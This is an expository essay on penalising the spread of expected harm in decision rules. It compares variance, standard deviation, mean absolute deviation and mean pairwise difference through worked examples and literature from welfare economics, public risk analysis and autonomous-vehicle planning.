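# Variance and other measures of spread as penalties on unequal harm

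## Expected harm and what a penalty on its spread does

Many decisions, such as where to build a levee or how to steer a car that cannot stop in time, expose several people to danger at once. A common way to choose is to estimate each person's expected harm from each available action, add up the estimates for each action, and take the action with the smallest total. The total doesn't show who bears the harm, so an action that puts all of it on one person can tie with an action that divides the same amount among a hundred. One proposed remedy is a dispersion penalty, a term added to the total that grows as people's expected harms move further apart. Economists, risk analysts and engineers have built such terms from several measures of spread, and the choice of measure can change which action ranks best. Whether the calculation should include any such term is also disputed.

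### Expected harm and the plain sum

A person's expected harm under an action is the harm that person would suffer in each possible outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability and summed. Suppose that swerving left gives a cyclist a 10% chance of an injury of severity 50, a 20% chance of an injury of severity 5, and otherwise no injury. The cyclist's expected harm is 0.1 × 50 + 0.2 × 5 = 6. The usual shorthand for person i is hᵢ:

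hᵢ = Σ (probability of an outcome) × (harm to person i in that outcome)

Three papers measure the severity of harm in different ways. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each road user's change of velocity in a collision by a constant for how vulnerable that type of road user is. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) takes severity, a number between 0 and 1, from a curve fitted to American crash records. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm more abstractly, as roughly the amount by which an action leaves someone below a default level of well-being.

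Beckers and colleagues point out that adding such numbers up assumes one unit of harm to one person counts the same as one unit to another. Measuring spread also assumes that zero means the same for everyone. Adding 2 to every score that one person could receive would not change the ranking of totals, but it would change every gap between that person and the rest.

A decision rule combines the hᵢ into a single score for each action and selects the action with the lowest score. The simplest rule uses the sum of the hᵢ. As long as the number of people n stays the same, the mean m = (1/n) Σ hᵢ ranks the actions the same way and is more convenient here.

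Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, illustrate what a sum of expected harms leaves out. A hundred people live in two cities, fifty in each. With probability x a hurricane will come, and it is equally likely to destroy either city and kill everyone there. If the government spends its whole emergency budget on one city, the risk there falls to zero and each resident of the other has a probability x/2 of dying. If it splits the budget, all hundred people face a probability of x/4. Expected deaths are 25x either way, but Gajdos and colleagues judge the split better on grounds of equity. Beckers and colleagues, who call summing the "obvious" method, give a starker example with equal expected harm, in which one policy is certain to harm a particular person and another gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm.

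A smaller example is easier to calculate with. Four people face three possible actions, with these expected harms for persons 1 to 4:

A = (6, 6, 0, 0)

B = (8, 3, 1, 0)

C = (4, 4, 4, 4)

The total harms in A, B and C are 12, 12 and 16, and the means are 3, 3 and 4. By total harm, A and B tie and C ranks last.

### Four measures of spread

The general form of a rule with a dispersion penalty is

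cost = m + λD

where D is some measure of how far apart the expected harms lie and λ (lambda) is the penalty weight, a number of zero or more. Setting λ to zero brings back the plain mean.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

V = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − m)²

Under B, the distances from the mean of 3 are 5, 0, −2 and −3. Their squares are 25, 0, 4 and 9, and the average of these squares, the variance, is 9.5. Squaring gives large distances more weight, so person 1 alone accounts for 25 of the total of 38. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as harm.

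The mean absolute deviation drops the signs instead of squaring:

M = (1/n) Σ |hᵢ − m|

For B that is (5 + 0 + 2 + 3)/4 = 2.5.

The mean pairwise difference makes no use of the mean at all. It takes every distinct pair of people, finds the gap between them, and averages the gaps:

P = [2/(n(n − 1))] Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|, summed over pairs with i < j

Four people make six pairs. Under B, the gaps are 5, 7, 8, 2, 3 and 1, which sum to 26 and average 4.33. Dividing P by twice the mean gives a form of the Gini coefficient, the index familiar from income statistics, which is 0.67 for A and 0.72 for B. The version in Frank Cowell's survey (2006, in *Inequality*) divides by n² where P divides by n(n − 1), which gives lower values of 0.50 and 0.54. The two versions always give the same ranking when the number of people is fixed.

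| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harms | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 8, 3, 1, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Variance | 9 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 3.08 | 0 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Mean pairwise difference | 4 | 4.33 | 0 |

None of the four measures depends on who bears the harm. If persons 3 and 4 bore it instead of persons 1 and 2, A's figures would be the same.

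Since A and B have equal means, any positive λ breaks the tie. A has the smaller penalty if spread is measured by the variance, the standard deviation or the pairwise difference, but B has the smaller penalty under the mean absolute deviation. So two people who agree on every number in the example, and agree that unequal harm deserves a penalty, could still choose opposite actions because they measure spread differently.

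Beckers and colleagues sketch another penalty on unequal harm, which adds a fixed amount to the total harm if the average harm to any listed group exceeds the general average by more than a set margin. If each person counts as a group and the margin is 4, the penalty applies to B, where person 1's harm is 5 above the mean, but not to A. Unlike the general form, this penalty has no effect while every group stays within the margin.

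### Lambda as an exchange rate

C spreads harm evenly, so its total is 4 whatever λ is. With a variance penalty, A's total is 3 + 9λ and B's is 3 + 9.5λ, so C's is lower than B's once λ exceeds 2/19 (about 0.105) and lower than both once λ exceeds 1/9. With the mean absolute deviation, C's total falls below A's first, once λ exceeds 1/3, and below B's once λ exceeds 0.4. With the pairwise difference, C's total is lower than both once λ exceeds 0.25.

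The weight λ sets how much extra mean harm the rule allows for each unit by which the spread falls. At λ = 0.25 on the pairwise difference, a four-unit fall in the spread exactly offsets a one-unit rise in mean harm, which is the change from A to C. Across four people, that rise adds four units of harm in total. Persons 1 and 2 each bear 2 units less, while persons 3 and 4 each bear 4 more. Anyone who sets λ above this threshold therefore accepts two units of added harm to some people for each unit of relief to others.

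The thresholds for different measures are not comparable. A λ of 1/9 on the variance is not a milder penalty than a λ of 0.4 on the mean absolute deviation just because the number is smaller, since variance is measured in squared units of harm, and its λ has to convert them back to units of harm.

To choose λ, Sarin (1983), in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, suggests asking a decision-maker to turn each unequal option into an equal one of the same overall badness. For A, the decision-maker would be asked what level of harm, borne by all four people alike, would be just as bad. Someone who answers 3.5 would accept an extra half a unit of mean harm to remove a pairwise difference of 4, which implies a λ of 0.125. An answer of 4 implies 0.25. This method reveals a person's λ but doesn't show what λ ought to be. Because D is zero when everyone bears the same harm, an action's cost is itself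 the equal level of harm that the rule treats as equivalent to the action. Cowell describes the counterpart for incomes, the "equally-distributed equivalent".

### The transfer principle and the Pareto principle

Two requirements come up often in arguments about these rules. The first is the transfer principle, which holds that moving harm from a more harmed person to a less harmed person, without reversing their order, is an improvement. It is also called the Pigou-Dalton principle, after two British economists. In *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, Dalton (1920) stated it for transfers of money from richer to poorer people and used it to test statisticians' existing measures of inequality.

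The variance passes the transfer test. If an amount t of harm moves from a person with harm x to a person with lower harm y, the variance across n people falls by 2t(x − y − t)/n, which is positive whenever t is smaller than the gap between them. The standard deviation falls too. Dalton found the standard deviation and the mean pairwise difference both "perfectly sensitive to transfers". He called the mean absolute deviation a bad measure because a transfer between two people on the same side of the mean leaves it unchanged, provided both stay on that side. His example was a tax on people just above the average income that pays for additional comforts for millionaires.

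That flaw explains the disagreement over A and B, which differ by two transfers of harm. The first moves 2 units from person 2 to person 1, which turns (6, 6, 0, 0) into (8, 4, 0, 0) and opens a gap between two people who are both above the mean. The second moves 1 unit from person 2 to person 3, which gives (8, 3, 1, 0) and narrows the gap between a person above the mean and a person below it. The variance rises from 9 to 11 and then falls to 9.5, and the pairwise difference rises from 4 to 4.67 and then falls to 4.33. The mean absolute deviation stays at 3 after the first transfer and falls to 2.5 after the second, so it reflects only the narrowing.

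The transfer principle does not rank A against B. One of the two steps makes things worse by its standard and the other makes them better, and no series of purely equalising transfers leads from A to B or from B to A. Someone can accept the principle and still think B fairer, perhaps because only one person there suffers badly. The principle also does not rank C against A or B. Dalton stated that it applies only where the total and the number of people stay constant, and C has a larger total. Comparing C with A requires a value for λ, which the principle does not supply.

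The second requirement is the Pareto principle, under which an action that is worse for some people and better for no one is never preferred. Cowell's survey includes a similar requirement called monotonicity, which requires social welfare to rise whenever one person's income rises and nobody else's changes. Choosing C over A does not breach the Pareto principle, because persons 1 and 2 are better off under C. The plain sum can never breach it, because adding harm to one person and removing it from no one always raises the total. A rule with a dispersion penalty may breach it, because extra harm can shrink the spread while raising the mean. Whether the rule breaches it in a given case depends on the measure and on λ.

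### Where the idea came from

The measures are older than their use on harm. Dalton was interested in incomes, and he objected to inequality because it reduces total welfare. An extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. He compared inequality to uneven rainfall over a farming region, which matters to the cultivator because it reduces the crop. With harm, if the hᵢ already measure how badly people fare, the total already includes the welfare lost to inequality, so a penalty on spread needs another justification.

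Analysts of public risk took up the question around 1980. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney observed that the usual indicators of fatal risk to the public, average risk per person and expected number of deaths, "do not promote equity". Gajdos and colleagues trace an extensive theoretical literature to Keeney's work. Sarin gave one of its simplest formulas, which adds up the distances between each person's probability of death and the average probability, then sets the weighted sum against the number of deaths. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, the distances sum to 1. If a fair coin decides which of them dies, the distances sum to 0. There is one death in both cases, so the formula favors the coin toss, although a measure of equality in results rather than chances would not separate the two.

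Designers of automated vehicles later used much the same formulas. Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner that generates many candidate paths for the car and calculates the risk each path imposes on each road user. Its cost function includes separately weighted terms for the mean risk and the average absolute difference in risk over distinct pairs of road users, along with terms for the greatest possible harm and for who is responsible for the danger. They added the pairwise term to keep the planner from lowering overall risk by exposing one individual to exceptionally high risk. Evans and colleagues proposed a rule based on squared deviations and mentioned the absolute distance from the mean as an alternative. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a driving system by trial and error on recorded traffic. Its risk cost function, modelled on that of Geisslinger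 and colleagues, includes a term that penalises large disparities.

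## The case for penalising squared deviations

### Why spread might count at all

In chapter 9 of *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome distinguishes two reasons to care about the spread of harm as well as its total. Communal egalitarians hold that equality is a good of the group, in addition to the sum of what is good for its members. Individualistic egalitarians hold that inequality is bad because it is unfair to particular people, and that this unfairness is one of the harms those people suffer.

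The communal view leads directly to a separate penalty. In the formula m + λD, the mean m measures harm to individuals, and λD measures a loss to the group that no single hᵢ includes. *Equality and Priority* (2005) also accounts for equality separately, but by multiplying instead of adding. It takes the sum of people's well-being, adjusted to give priority to the badly off, and multiplies it by a measure of how equal the distribution is.

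Broome himself prefers the individualistic view, which fits a penalty less neatly. His theory of fairness concerns people's claims to some good, and where the claims are equally strong, *Treating Broome Fairly* reduces it to one principle: "Treat equal claims equally." Whether one person is treated fairly depends on how others are treated. A complete estimate of hᵢ would therefore already include the unfairness to person i, and adding a penalty would count it twice. In practice the estimates cover only injury and death. A penalty can then account for the unfairness they omit, but its size should reflect how badly each person is wronged.

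### What squaring does

The variance looks at first like a poor record of anyone's complaint. It adds up squared distances from the mean, and people below the mean, who escaped most of the harm, contribute to it as well as the victims. But the variance also equals half the average squared difference over all ordered pairs of people, counting each person's zero difference from themselves:

V = (1/2n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (hᵢ − hⱼ)²

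Under action B, with expected harms of 8, 3, 1 and 0, the squares of the six gaps between people sum to 152. Dividing this sum by n², where n is the number of people, gives the variance of 9.5. An individualistic egalitarian can treat each pair's squared gap as the worse-off person's complaint against the other. The variance is then the total of these complaints divided by n², and people who escaped harm have no complaint against those who did not.

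Squaring makes large gaps count more than proportionally. A gap of 8 contributes as much as sixteen gaps of 2, whereas in a measure based on absolute differences it would contribute as much as four. Where people live and how they travel constantly create small differences in risk, and few people would say they had been singled out by them. Someone who bears nearly all of a danger that others escape has a different sort of grievance. Squaring is one way to put that judgment into a formula, although the judgment doesn't require an exponent of exactly two.

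The effect on decisions is clearest when the options vary continuously. Suppose two neighbourhoods of equal size each face an expected harm of 10 per resident, and a city has 6 units of flood protection to divide between them. Each unit lowers the harm per resident by 2 in the eastern neighbourhood and by 1 in the western one. Putting 5 units in the east and 1 in the west gives the smallest mean harm, 4.5, but leaves harms of 0 and 9. Putting 2 units in the east and 4 in the west equalises the harms at 6, which raises the mean to 6.

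With a variance penalty, the best amount to spend in the east is 2 + 1/(9λ) units, up to the limit of 5. A λ of 1/18 gives harms of 2 and 8, a λ of 1/9 gives 4 and 7, and a λ of 2/9 gives 5 and 6.5. With the mean absolute deviation, any λ below 1/3 leaves the harms at 0 and 9, and any λ above it moves them to 6 and 6. Narrowing the gap slightly reduces an absolute penalty by the same amount however wide the gap is, but the reduction in a squared penalty shrinks towards zero as the gap closes. A squared penalty therefore leads to a compromise, and in a problem like this one it never closes the gap completely.

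The variance is also easy to minimise. A small increase in person i's harm changes it at the rate 2(hᵢ − m)/n, with no corners or jumps, so a planner can find the best division of a budget with calculus or any standard gradient-descent method. The mean absolute deviation, by contrast, has a corner wherever someone's harm equals the mean. This convenience is not an ethical reason to prefer the variance, and it disappears when the planner is choosing among a few separate actions.

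Every equalising transfer lowers the variance, and the reduction grows with the gap between the two people. A small transfer between people 8 units apart lowers it about four times as much as the same transfer between people 2 units apart.

Finally, the variance splits exactly into a part within groups and a part between them. For groups with population shares w, means m_g and variances V_g,

V = Σ w V_g + Σ w (m_g − m)²

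Suppose persons 1 and 2 are cyclists and persons 3 and 4 are car passengers. Under B, the cyclists' harms of 8 and 3 have a mean of 5.5 and a variance of 6.25, and the passengers' harms of 1 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The within-group part is the average of the two variances, 3.25. Each group mean lies 2.5 from the overall mean of 3, so the between-group part is 6.25, and the total variance is 9.5. Under A, both cyclists face 6 and both passengers face 0, so the whole variance of 9 lies between the groups. The totals are close, but A is worse for someone who objects mainly to cyclists as a class bearing the danger, and that person can give the between-group part a larger λ. The mean pairwise difference can't generally be split this way, because the two parts don't add up to the total when the groups' ranges overlap.

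### Squares in the analysis of public risk

Analysts of public risk used squares, though not always where one might expect. Sarin, whose formula for equality in chances adds up absolute deviations, proposed a separate index for equality in results. If y out of N people die, one version of that index is

(2y − N)²/N²

averaged over the possible numbers of deaths. It equals 1 when everyone dies or no one does, and 0 when exactly half die. With death scored as 1 and survival as 0, a line of algebra turns the index into 1 − 4V, so it is a variance penalty on what actually happens to people.

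Sarin started by counting, for each person, how many others came off worse. One death among four people gives a total of three such comparisons, two deaths give four, and three deaths give three. Sarin observed that variance ranks these outcomes in the same order. It must, because the gap between a death and a survival is always 1, which squaring leaves unchanged. All-or-nothing outcomes therefore give no reason to prefer squares to absolute differences. The choice matters for probabilities and expected harms, which can take intermediate values. For these, Sarin used absolute deviations while noting that other measures were possible.

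Sarin's full model sums three weighted terms, for the number of deaths, equality in results and equality in chances. In an illustration with two people, the term for deaths is −(y/N)², which makes two deaths four times as bad as one. A coin toss that decides whether both people die or both live has the same expected deaths as one that decides which of them dies. The first toss does worse on the deaths term but better on equality in results, and it scores higher overall if the weight on equality in results exceeds a quarter of the weight on deaths.

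Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, modelled the same three concerns with a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, whose expected value ranks risky options. Sarin describes its components as general functions of the number of deaths and of individuals' probabilities of dying, whereas Sarin's own model uses specific indices. Such a general model can include a squared penalty but gives no particular argument for one. Location theory, which studies where to put public facilities, has its own literature on squared deviations, including Maimon (1986), *The variance equity measure in locational decision theory*.

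### An argument from axioms

Unlike the risk analysts, Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, argue that squares follow from more basic requirements. They start from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and society all rank risky options by expected utility, and society respects what individuals agree on, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Under such a sum, society is indifferent between giving an indivisible good to one of two equally deserving people and tossing a coin for it. Epstein and Segal wanted a theory in which the coin toss is better.

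They keep expected utility for individuals. For society they require a continuous ranking, in which slight changes in probability cannot produce sudden reversals, and a strong Pareto condition, under which a lottery that is better for someone and worse for no one is better overall. In place of expected utility at the social level they put two weaker conditions:

- Mixture symmetry. If society is indifferent between lotteries p and q, then a one-third chance of p with a two-thirds chance of q is exactly as good as a two-thirds chance of p with a one-third chance of q. The same holds for any other pair of mirrored odds.
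- Randomisation preference. If society is indifferent between p and q, but one person prefers p and another prefers q, then a fair coin toss between them is strictly better than either.

Epstein and Segal prove that all these conditions hold if and only if a quadratic function of individuals' expected utilities represents society's ranking. The function must rise with each person's utility and give the midpoint between two different but equally good distributions a higher value than either of them.

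As the probabilities shift gradually from those of p to those of q, a quadratic function traces a parabola. If its two ends are equally high, the parabola is symmetric about the middle, as mixture symmetry requires. If it also bends downward, it peaks in the middle, so the fair coin toss is the best mixture. The harder half of the proof shows that no other kind of function behaves this way for every pair of lotteries, apart from relabellings that leave the ranking unchanged.

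The quadratic family is large, and it includes functions that favour some people over others. Epstein and Segal single out the members that treat everyone alike and give the same ranking when all utilities are multiplied by a common factor. With μ for mean utility, these take the form

W = μ² − KV

where K is a positive number no greater than 1/(n − 1). They connect the variance term with Amartya Sen's argument in *On Economic Inequality* (1973) that a social welfare function should reflect the dispersion of utilities as well as their sum.

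The theorem counts against penalties on absolute differences. A rule that adds a multiple of the mean pairwise difference to the mean ranks expected harms of (6, 3, 0) and (6.5, 2, 0.5) as equally bad. Persons 1 and 3 prefer the first distribution, and person 2 prefers the second. A coin toss between them gives expected harms of (6.25, 2.5, 0.25), which have the same mean and the same mean pairwise difference as the two original distributions. The rule therefore ranks the toss as no better than either distribution, which violates randomisation preference.

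The strength of this argument depends mostly on mixture symmetry, because many curved functions other than quadratics also favour randomising. Epstein and Segal defend the condition on grounds of impartiality. If the claims of those who favour p and those who favour q balance, tilting the odds towards p should be no better than tilting them equally far towards q. They also explain why the condition applies to lotteries and not to bundles of goods. Someone indifferent between a bottle of wine and a steak may still care whether dinner is mostly wine or mostly steak, but a lottery ends in one or the other.

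But a similar condition for three equally good lotteries, under which swapping the odds of any two makes no difference, implies that randomising has no value. Epstein and Segal reject the three-lottery version, arguing that a third option can break the symmetry between the other two. That is a fair reply, but a reader who finds both versions equally natural will trust the two-lottery version less.

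The theorem also doesn't justify every variance penalty. The cap on K prevents the symmetric function from penalising a gain in one person's utility, but it also makes the function quite mild. With four people, K can't exceed 1/3. If utility is a fixed level minus harm, and everyone's utility is positive, the function ranks A, with harms of (6, 6, 0, 0), above C, with 4 for everyone, at every permitted K. The simpler m + λV is also quadratic, but it meets the strong Pareto condition only if no possible lottery leaves anyone's harm 1/(2λ) or more below the mean. Someone who wants λ large enough to choose C has to check that limit against the whole range of outcomes, and the theorem doesn't support using the penalty beyond it.

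### Objections and replies

Sen and Anthony Atkinson, the latter in "On the Measurement of Inequality" (1970), criticised the variance because a transfer of a given size across a given gap counts the same at every level. For example, moving one unit of harm from a person at 50 to a person at 47 lowers the variance exactly as much as moving one unit from a person at 3 to a person at 0. The first two people may be facing lifelong disability while the other two face bruises, and it seems odd that reducing the gap between the first two is worth no more.

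A defender can answer that this complaint is about how badly off people are, while the variance is supposed to measure only how far apart they are. If severe harm deserves extra weight, the hᵢ should include that weight before anyone measures the spread. *Equality and Priority* separates the two concerns in this way. Squaring the harms themselves, instead of their distances from the mean, combines both concerns in one number.

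The answer works well for a communal egalitarian, who values equality as a pattern. It is weaker for someone who reads the variance as a total of complaints, since it's hard to see why a complaint should ignore how badly the complainant fares. The variance also doesn't distinguish one person being singled out for harm from one person being singled out for safety. Harms of (7, 3, 3, 3) and (1, 5, 5, 5) both have a mean of 4 and a variance of 3. The mean absolute deviation and the mean pairwise difference are also the same for both, so the example is no reason to switch to absolute differences. But it suggests that people who care mainly about victims want something other than a measure of spread.

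Another objection is that variance is in squared units of harm, so the choice of scale can change the decision unless λ changes with it. At λ = 0.05, A is better than C because its total is 3 + 0.45 = 3.45 and C's is 4. If we multiply every harm by 10 and keep λ the same, A's total becomes 30 + 45 = 75 and C's only 40, so C is now better, although the people and the dangers are the same. A careful designer will correct for this by dividing λ by 10. But a person who copies a weight from another system can easily miss the problem, because nothing in the formula shows which scale the weight was tuned for. A weight tuned for severity scores between 0 and 1 has no meaning in a system that scores harm by changes in velocity.

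Epstein and Segal's function avoids the problem, since μ² and the variance grow by the same factor when utility is rescaled. However, its rankings depend on where the zero point is set. For two people at the largest permitted K, which is 1, the function is the product of the two utilities. It ranks (2.5, 2.5) above (1, 5), because 6.25 is more than 5. Adding 10 to every utility reverses the order, because the products become 156.25 and 165. Such a shift does not change the rankings given by m + λV, which needs only a fixed unit. The choice between them therefore depends partly on whether the unit or the zero of a harm or well-being scale is more trustworthy.

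Squaring also gives a single extreme estimate great influence, so one bad estimate could decide which action is chosen. Suppose nine people have an expected harm of 1 and a tenth has an expected harm of 11. The mean is 2 and the variance is 9. If someone revises the highest figure to 21, the mean rises to 3 and the variance to 36. At λ = 0.1, the mean plus λ times the variance rises from 2.9 to 6.6, and nearly three-quarters of that increase comes from the variance penalty.

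If the figure of 21 is right, the penalty is working as intended, because one person does face far more danger than everyone else. The objection applies only when the estimate is unreliable. Even then, removing extreme values as a rule would hide the people the penalty is meant to protect. A scale with an upper limit helps, since the variance of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25.

However, independent errors in the estimates inflate the variance on average, even when they cancel out in the mean. If each of ten estimates has an error with a standard deviation of 2, the measured variance will exceed the true one by 3.6 on average. An action whose effects are hard to predict will therefore look more unequal than one whose effects are just as unequal but well understood. An analyst who knows the size of the errors can calculate the average excess and subtract it. Without that correction,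 the analyst may penalise uncertainty as if it were inequality.

### What the square root changes

Taking the square root of the variance solves the problem with units. The standard deviation scales in proportion to harm, so λ becomes a plain number that doesn't change with the scale. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would give a relative measure. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher used the standard deviation in *Distributive Justice* (1966), where he proposed judging a distribution of goods by its "effective average", the mean minus half the standard deviation. For harms the sign is reversed, so the score is the mean plus half the standard deviation. A then scores 4.5, B about 4.54 and C 4, so Rescher's weight favours C, the equal distribution, even though its total harm is a third higher.

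Taking the square root also reduces the effect of extreme estimates. In the example with ten people, revising the highest figure from 11 to 21 doubles the standard deviation from 3 to 6 but quadruples the variance.

The standard deviation has these advantages but lacks several of the properties that recommended squares. The within-group and between-group parts no longer sum to the total. Under B the standard deviations within the two groups are 2.5 and 0.5, which average 1.5, and the between-group figure is 2.5. These sum to 4, but the overall standard deviation is 3.08. The compromise between total harm and equality can also stop being gradual. With two neighbourhoods of equal size, the standard deviation is half the gap between them, the same as the mean absolute deviation, so the flood budget jumps from harms of 0 and 9 to harms of 6 and 6 as λ passes 1/3. The formula also has a corner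 at perfect equality, where slope-following methods can have difficulty.

The worst effect of using the standard deviation instead of the variance is that the value of helping one person comes to depend on how unequal harms are among everybody else. If four people have harms of 4, 2, 3 and 3, moving one unit from the first person to the second leaves everyone with 3, which lowers the variance by 0.5 and the standard deviation by 0.71. If the third person's harm is 13 instead, the same transfer still lowers the variance by 0.5 but lowers the standard deviation by only 0.06. The inequality between the first two people now counts for less than a tenth of what it did, although only the third person's harm is different.

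## The case for penalising absolute differences

A penalty can also stay in units of harm by using absolute differences. Two measures do this, the mean absolute deviation and the mean pairwise difference. They are easy to confuse, but the transfer in the last example affects them quite differently. When four people have harms of 4, 2, 3 and 3, moving one unit of harm from the first person to the second lowers the mean absolute deviation by 0.5 and the mean pairwise difference by 1. If the third person's harm is 13 instead, the same transfer lowers the mean pairwise difference by 0.67 and leaves the mean absolute deviation unchanged.

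### What each measure registers

The person with a harm of 13 pulls the mean up to 5.5, which leaves the other three below it, so transfers among those three don't change the mean absolute deviation. Dalton criticised this flaw, which can hide large changes. Harms of (7, 7, 1, 1), (9, 5, 1, 1) and (10, 4, 1, 1) all have a mean of 4 and a mean absolute deviation of 3, although person 1's harm rises from 7 to 10 and person 2's falls from 7 to 4. The mean pairwise difference rises from 4 to 4.67 and then to 5.

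This insensitivity arises because half the sum of the deviations is the amount of harm that would have to move between people to bring everyone to the mean. In all three distributions that amount is 6 units, regardless of which people above the mean give them up. The measure is therefore useful for finding how much redistribution equality would take, but not for keeping one person from being singled out.

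The pairwise difference registers every equalising transfer, but by rank. If h₍₁₎ is the greatest harm, h₍₂₎ the next greatest and so on, then

P = [2/(n(n − 1))] Σ (n + 1 − 2k) h₍ₖ₎

With four people the multipliers are 3, 1, −1 and −3. The greatest harm is the larger number in three gaps, so it counts three times, and the smallest harm is subtracted three times. For B, with harms of 8, 3, 1 and 0, this gives 24 + 3 − 1 − 0 = 26, the sum of the six gaps.

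Because the multipliers depend only on rank, a transfer of a given size that leaves the order unchanged changes P in proportion to the number of places between the two people, regardless of the gap in their harms. Suppose the harms are 20, 10, 9 and 0. Moving half a unit from the person at 20 to the person at 10 lowers P from 10.17 to 10, and so does moving half a unit from the person at 10 to the person at 9. The variance falls 19 times as much in the first case.

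In a large population this can produce odd results. Suppose that among a hundred people, one has a harm of 40, one has 30, one has 10, ninety-six have 5 and one has 0. Moving a unit of harm from the person at 10 to the person at 0 counts 97 times as much under P as moving a unit from the person at 40 to the person at 30, although the gap is 10 in both cases. The transfer at the top narrows the gap between the two people involved, but its effects on their gaps with the other 98 cancel out, because the person at 40 moves towards those 98 and the person at 30 moves away. The transfer lower down also brings both people closer to the ninety-six at 5. Anyone whose main concern is the person at 40 will think P weights these transfers wrongly.

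### Complaints against the average and against other people

In *Inequality* (1993), the philosopher Larry Temkin analyses inequality as a set of complaints that worse-off people have. The size of a person's complaint could be their distance from the average, from the best-off person, or from everyone who is better off. Someone judging the whole distribution could then add up the complaints without weighting them, give larger ones extra weight, or consider only the worst-off person's complaint.

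For a group of n people, both absolute measures are proportional to a sum of unweighted complaints. Complaints against the average sum to nM/2, where M is the mean absolute deviation. People with below-average harm have no complaint, but their distances from the mean sum to the same amount as the distances above it, so including them doubles the total. Complaints against everyone better off sum to n(n − 1)P/2, where P is the mean absolute difference between pairs of people.

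| | A: 6, 6, 0, 0 | B: 8, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints against the average | 3, 3, 0, 0 (total 6) | 5, 0, 0, 0 (total 5) |
| Complaints against everyone better off | 12, 12, 0, 0 (total 24) | 20, 5, 1, 0 (total 26) |

The two measures rank A and B differently because they differ in whom they treat as having a complaint. Under B, person 2 bears exactly the average harm, so dividing the same total equally would not have spared person 2 anything. That is a reason to say that person 2 has no complaint. But two other people bear less, and it isn't obvious why person 1's bad luck should invalidate person 2's objection to that.

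In the example with harms of 4, 2, 3 and 3, the person at 4 has a complaint against the average of 3, but loses it once another person's harm rises to 13, even though nothing has improved for them. Complaints against everyone who is better off don't vanish in this way, which is a good reason to prefer the pairwise difference.

The penalty doesn't change when harm is transferred between people on the same side of the average, because it simply adds up their complaints. Someone who prefers the average as a baseline could square each complaint before adding. Harms of (7, 7, 1, 1) then give 9 + 9 = 18 and harms of (10, 4, 1, 1) give 36, so the more concentrated harms get a larger penalty. Transfers between two people with below-average harm still don't count, because neither has a complaint.

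Temkin also considers a sequence of cases in which a thousand people fall into two groups, with one person worse off at the start and 999 at the end. If k out of n people bear one unit of harm and the rest bear none, then

P = 2k(n − k)/(n(n − 1))

which rises until half the people are harmed and then falls. The mean absolute deviation follows the same path. Other complaint readings disagree: total complaints against the best-off person rise throughout, while a single victim's complaint against the average falls throughout.

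The two absolute measures give the same inequality for one victim among a thousand as for one survivor among a thousand. In *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) encountered the same symmetry in the trolley problem, where a vehicle must kill either one person or five. The pairwise differences in harm among those six people sum to 5 either way, so only total harm favours killing one.

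### The worse off of two people drawn at random

The pairwise difference has a second interpretation, which doesn't depend on a theory of complaints. If we draw two different people at random and note the larger of their expected harms, the average over all possible draws is m + P/2, where m is the mean harm and P is the mean pairwise difference.

The proof takes two steps. For any two numbers a and b,

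max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

We now average both sides over all distinct pairs. The first term on the right averages to m, because everyone appears in the same number of pairs, and the second averages to P/2.

For A the formula gives 3 + 2 = 5. Counting pairs gives the same result. Five of the six pairs include someone with a harm of 6 and the other pair has no harm, so the larger harm in each pair averages 30/6 = 5. B scores 5.17, and C, where everyone bears 4, scores 4.

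This gives the penalty weight a meaning that it lacks with the variance. For any λ up to 1/2,

m + λP = (1 − 2λ) × (mean harm) + 2λ × (expected harm of the worse off of two)

A λ of 0.25 therefore puts half the weight on the average person and half on the worse off member of a pair. A then scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4, the same as C, so the rule switches between them at that value. A λ above 0.5 would give the less harmed member of each pair a negative weight.

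### Rank weights and Buchak's argument from risk

The same rule can be written as a weighted sum of harms ranked by size. With four people and a λ of 1/2, the weights from the greatest harm to the smallest are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. At a λ of 1/4 they are 3/8, 7/24, 5/24 and 1/8. This version gives more weight to harm that falls on people who are worse off than others, without referring to inequality.

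In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends weights of this kind with an argument that starts from one person's gamble. A risky job offers a 20% chance of a life with utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, just above the 4 that a safe job guarantees.

Buchak describes the gamble as a series of gains. It guarantees 1, adds 3 with probability 0.8, adds 2 more with probability 0.3 and adds a final 1 with probability 0.01. A cautious person may give less weight to gains that arrive only when things go well. Buchak represents this with a risk function r(p), which replaces each probability. If r(p) = p², the gamble is worth

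1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.1001

and the safe job is better. The same arithmetic can evaluate a society in which 20% of people have lives worth 1, 50% have lives worth 4, and so on.

Buchak uses p² only as an illustration, but it matches the pairwise penalty closely. The chance that two independent draws both reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does. So 3.1001 is also the expected utility of the worse off of two people drawn at random, if the same person can be drawn twice. Allowing repeats hardly matters in a large population, where p² corresponds to a λ of 1/2. For smaller values of λ, the corresponding function is r(p) = (1 − 2λ)p + 2λp².

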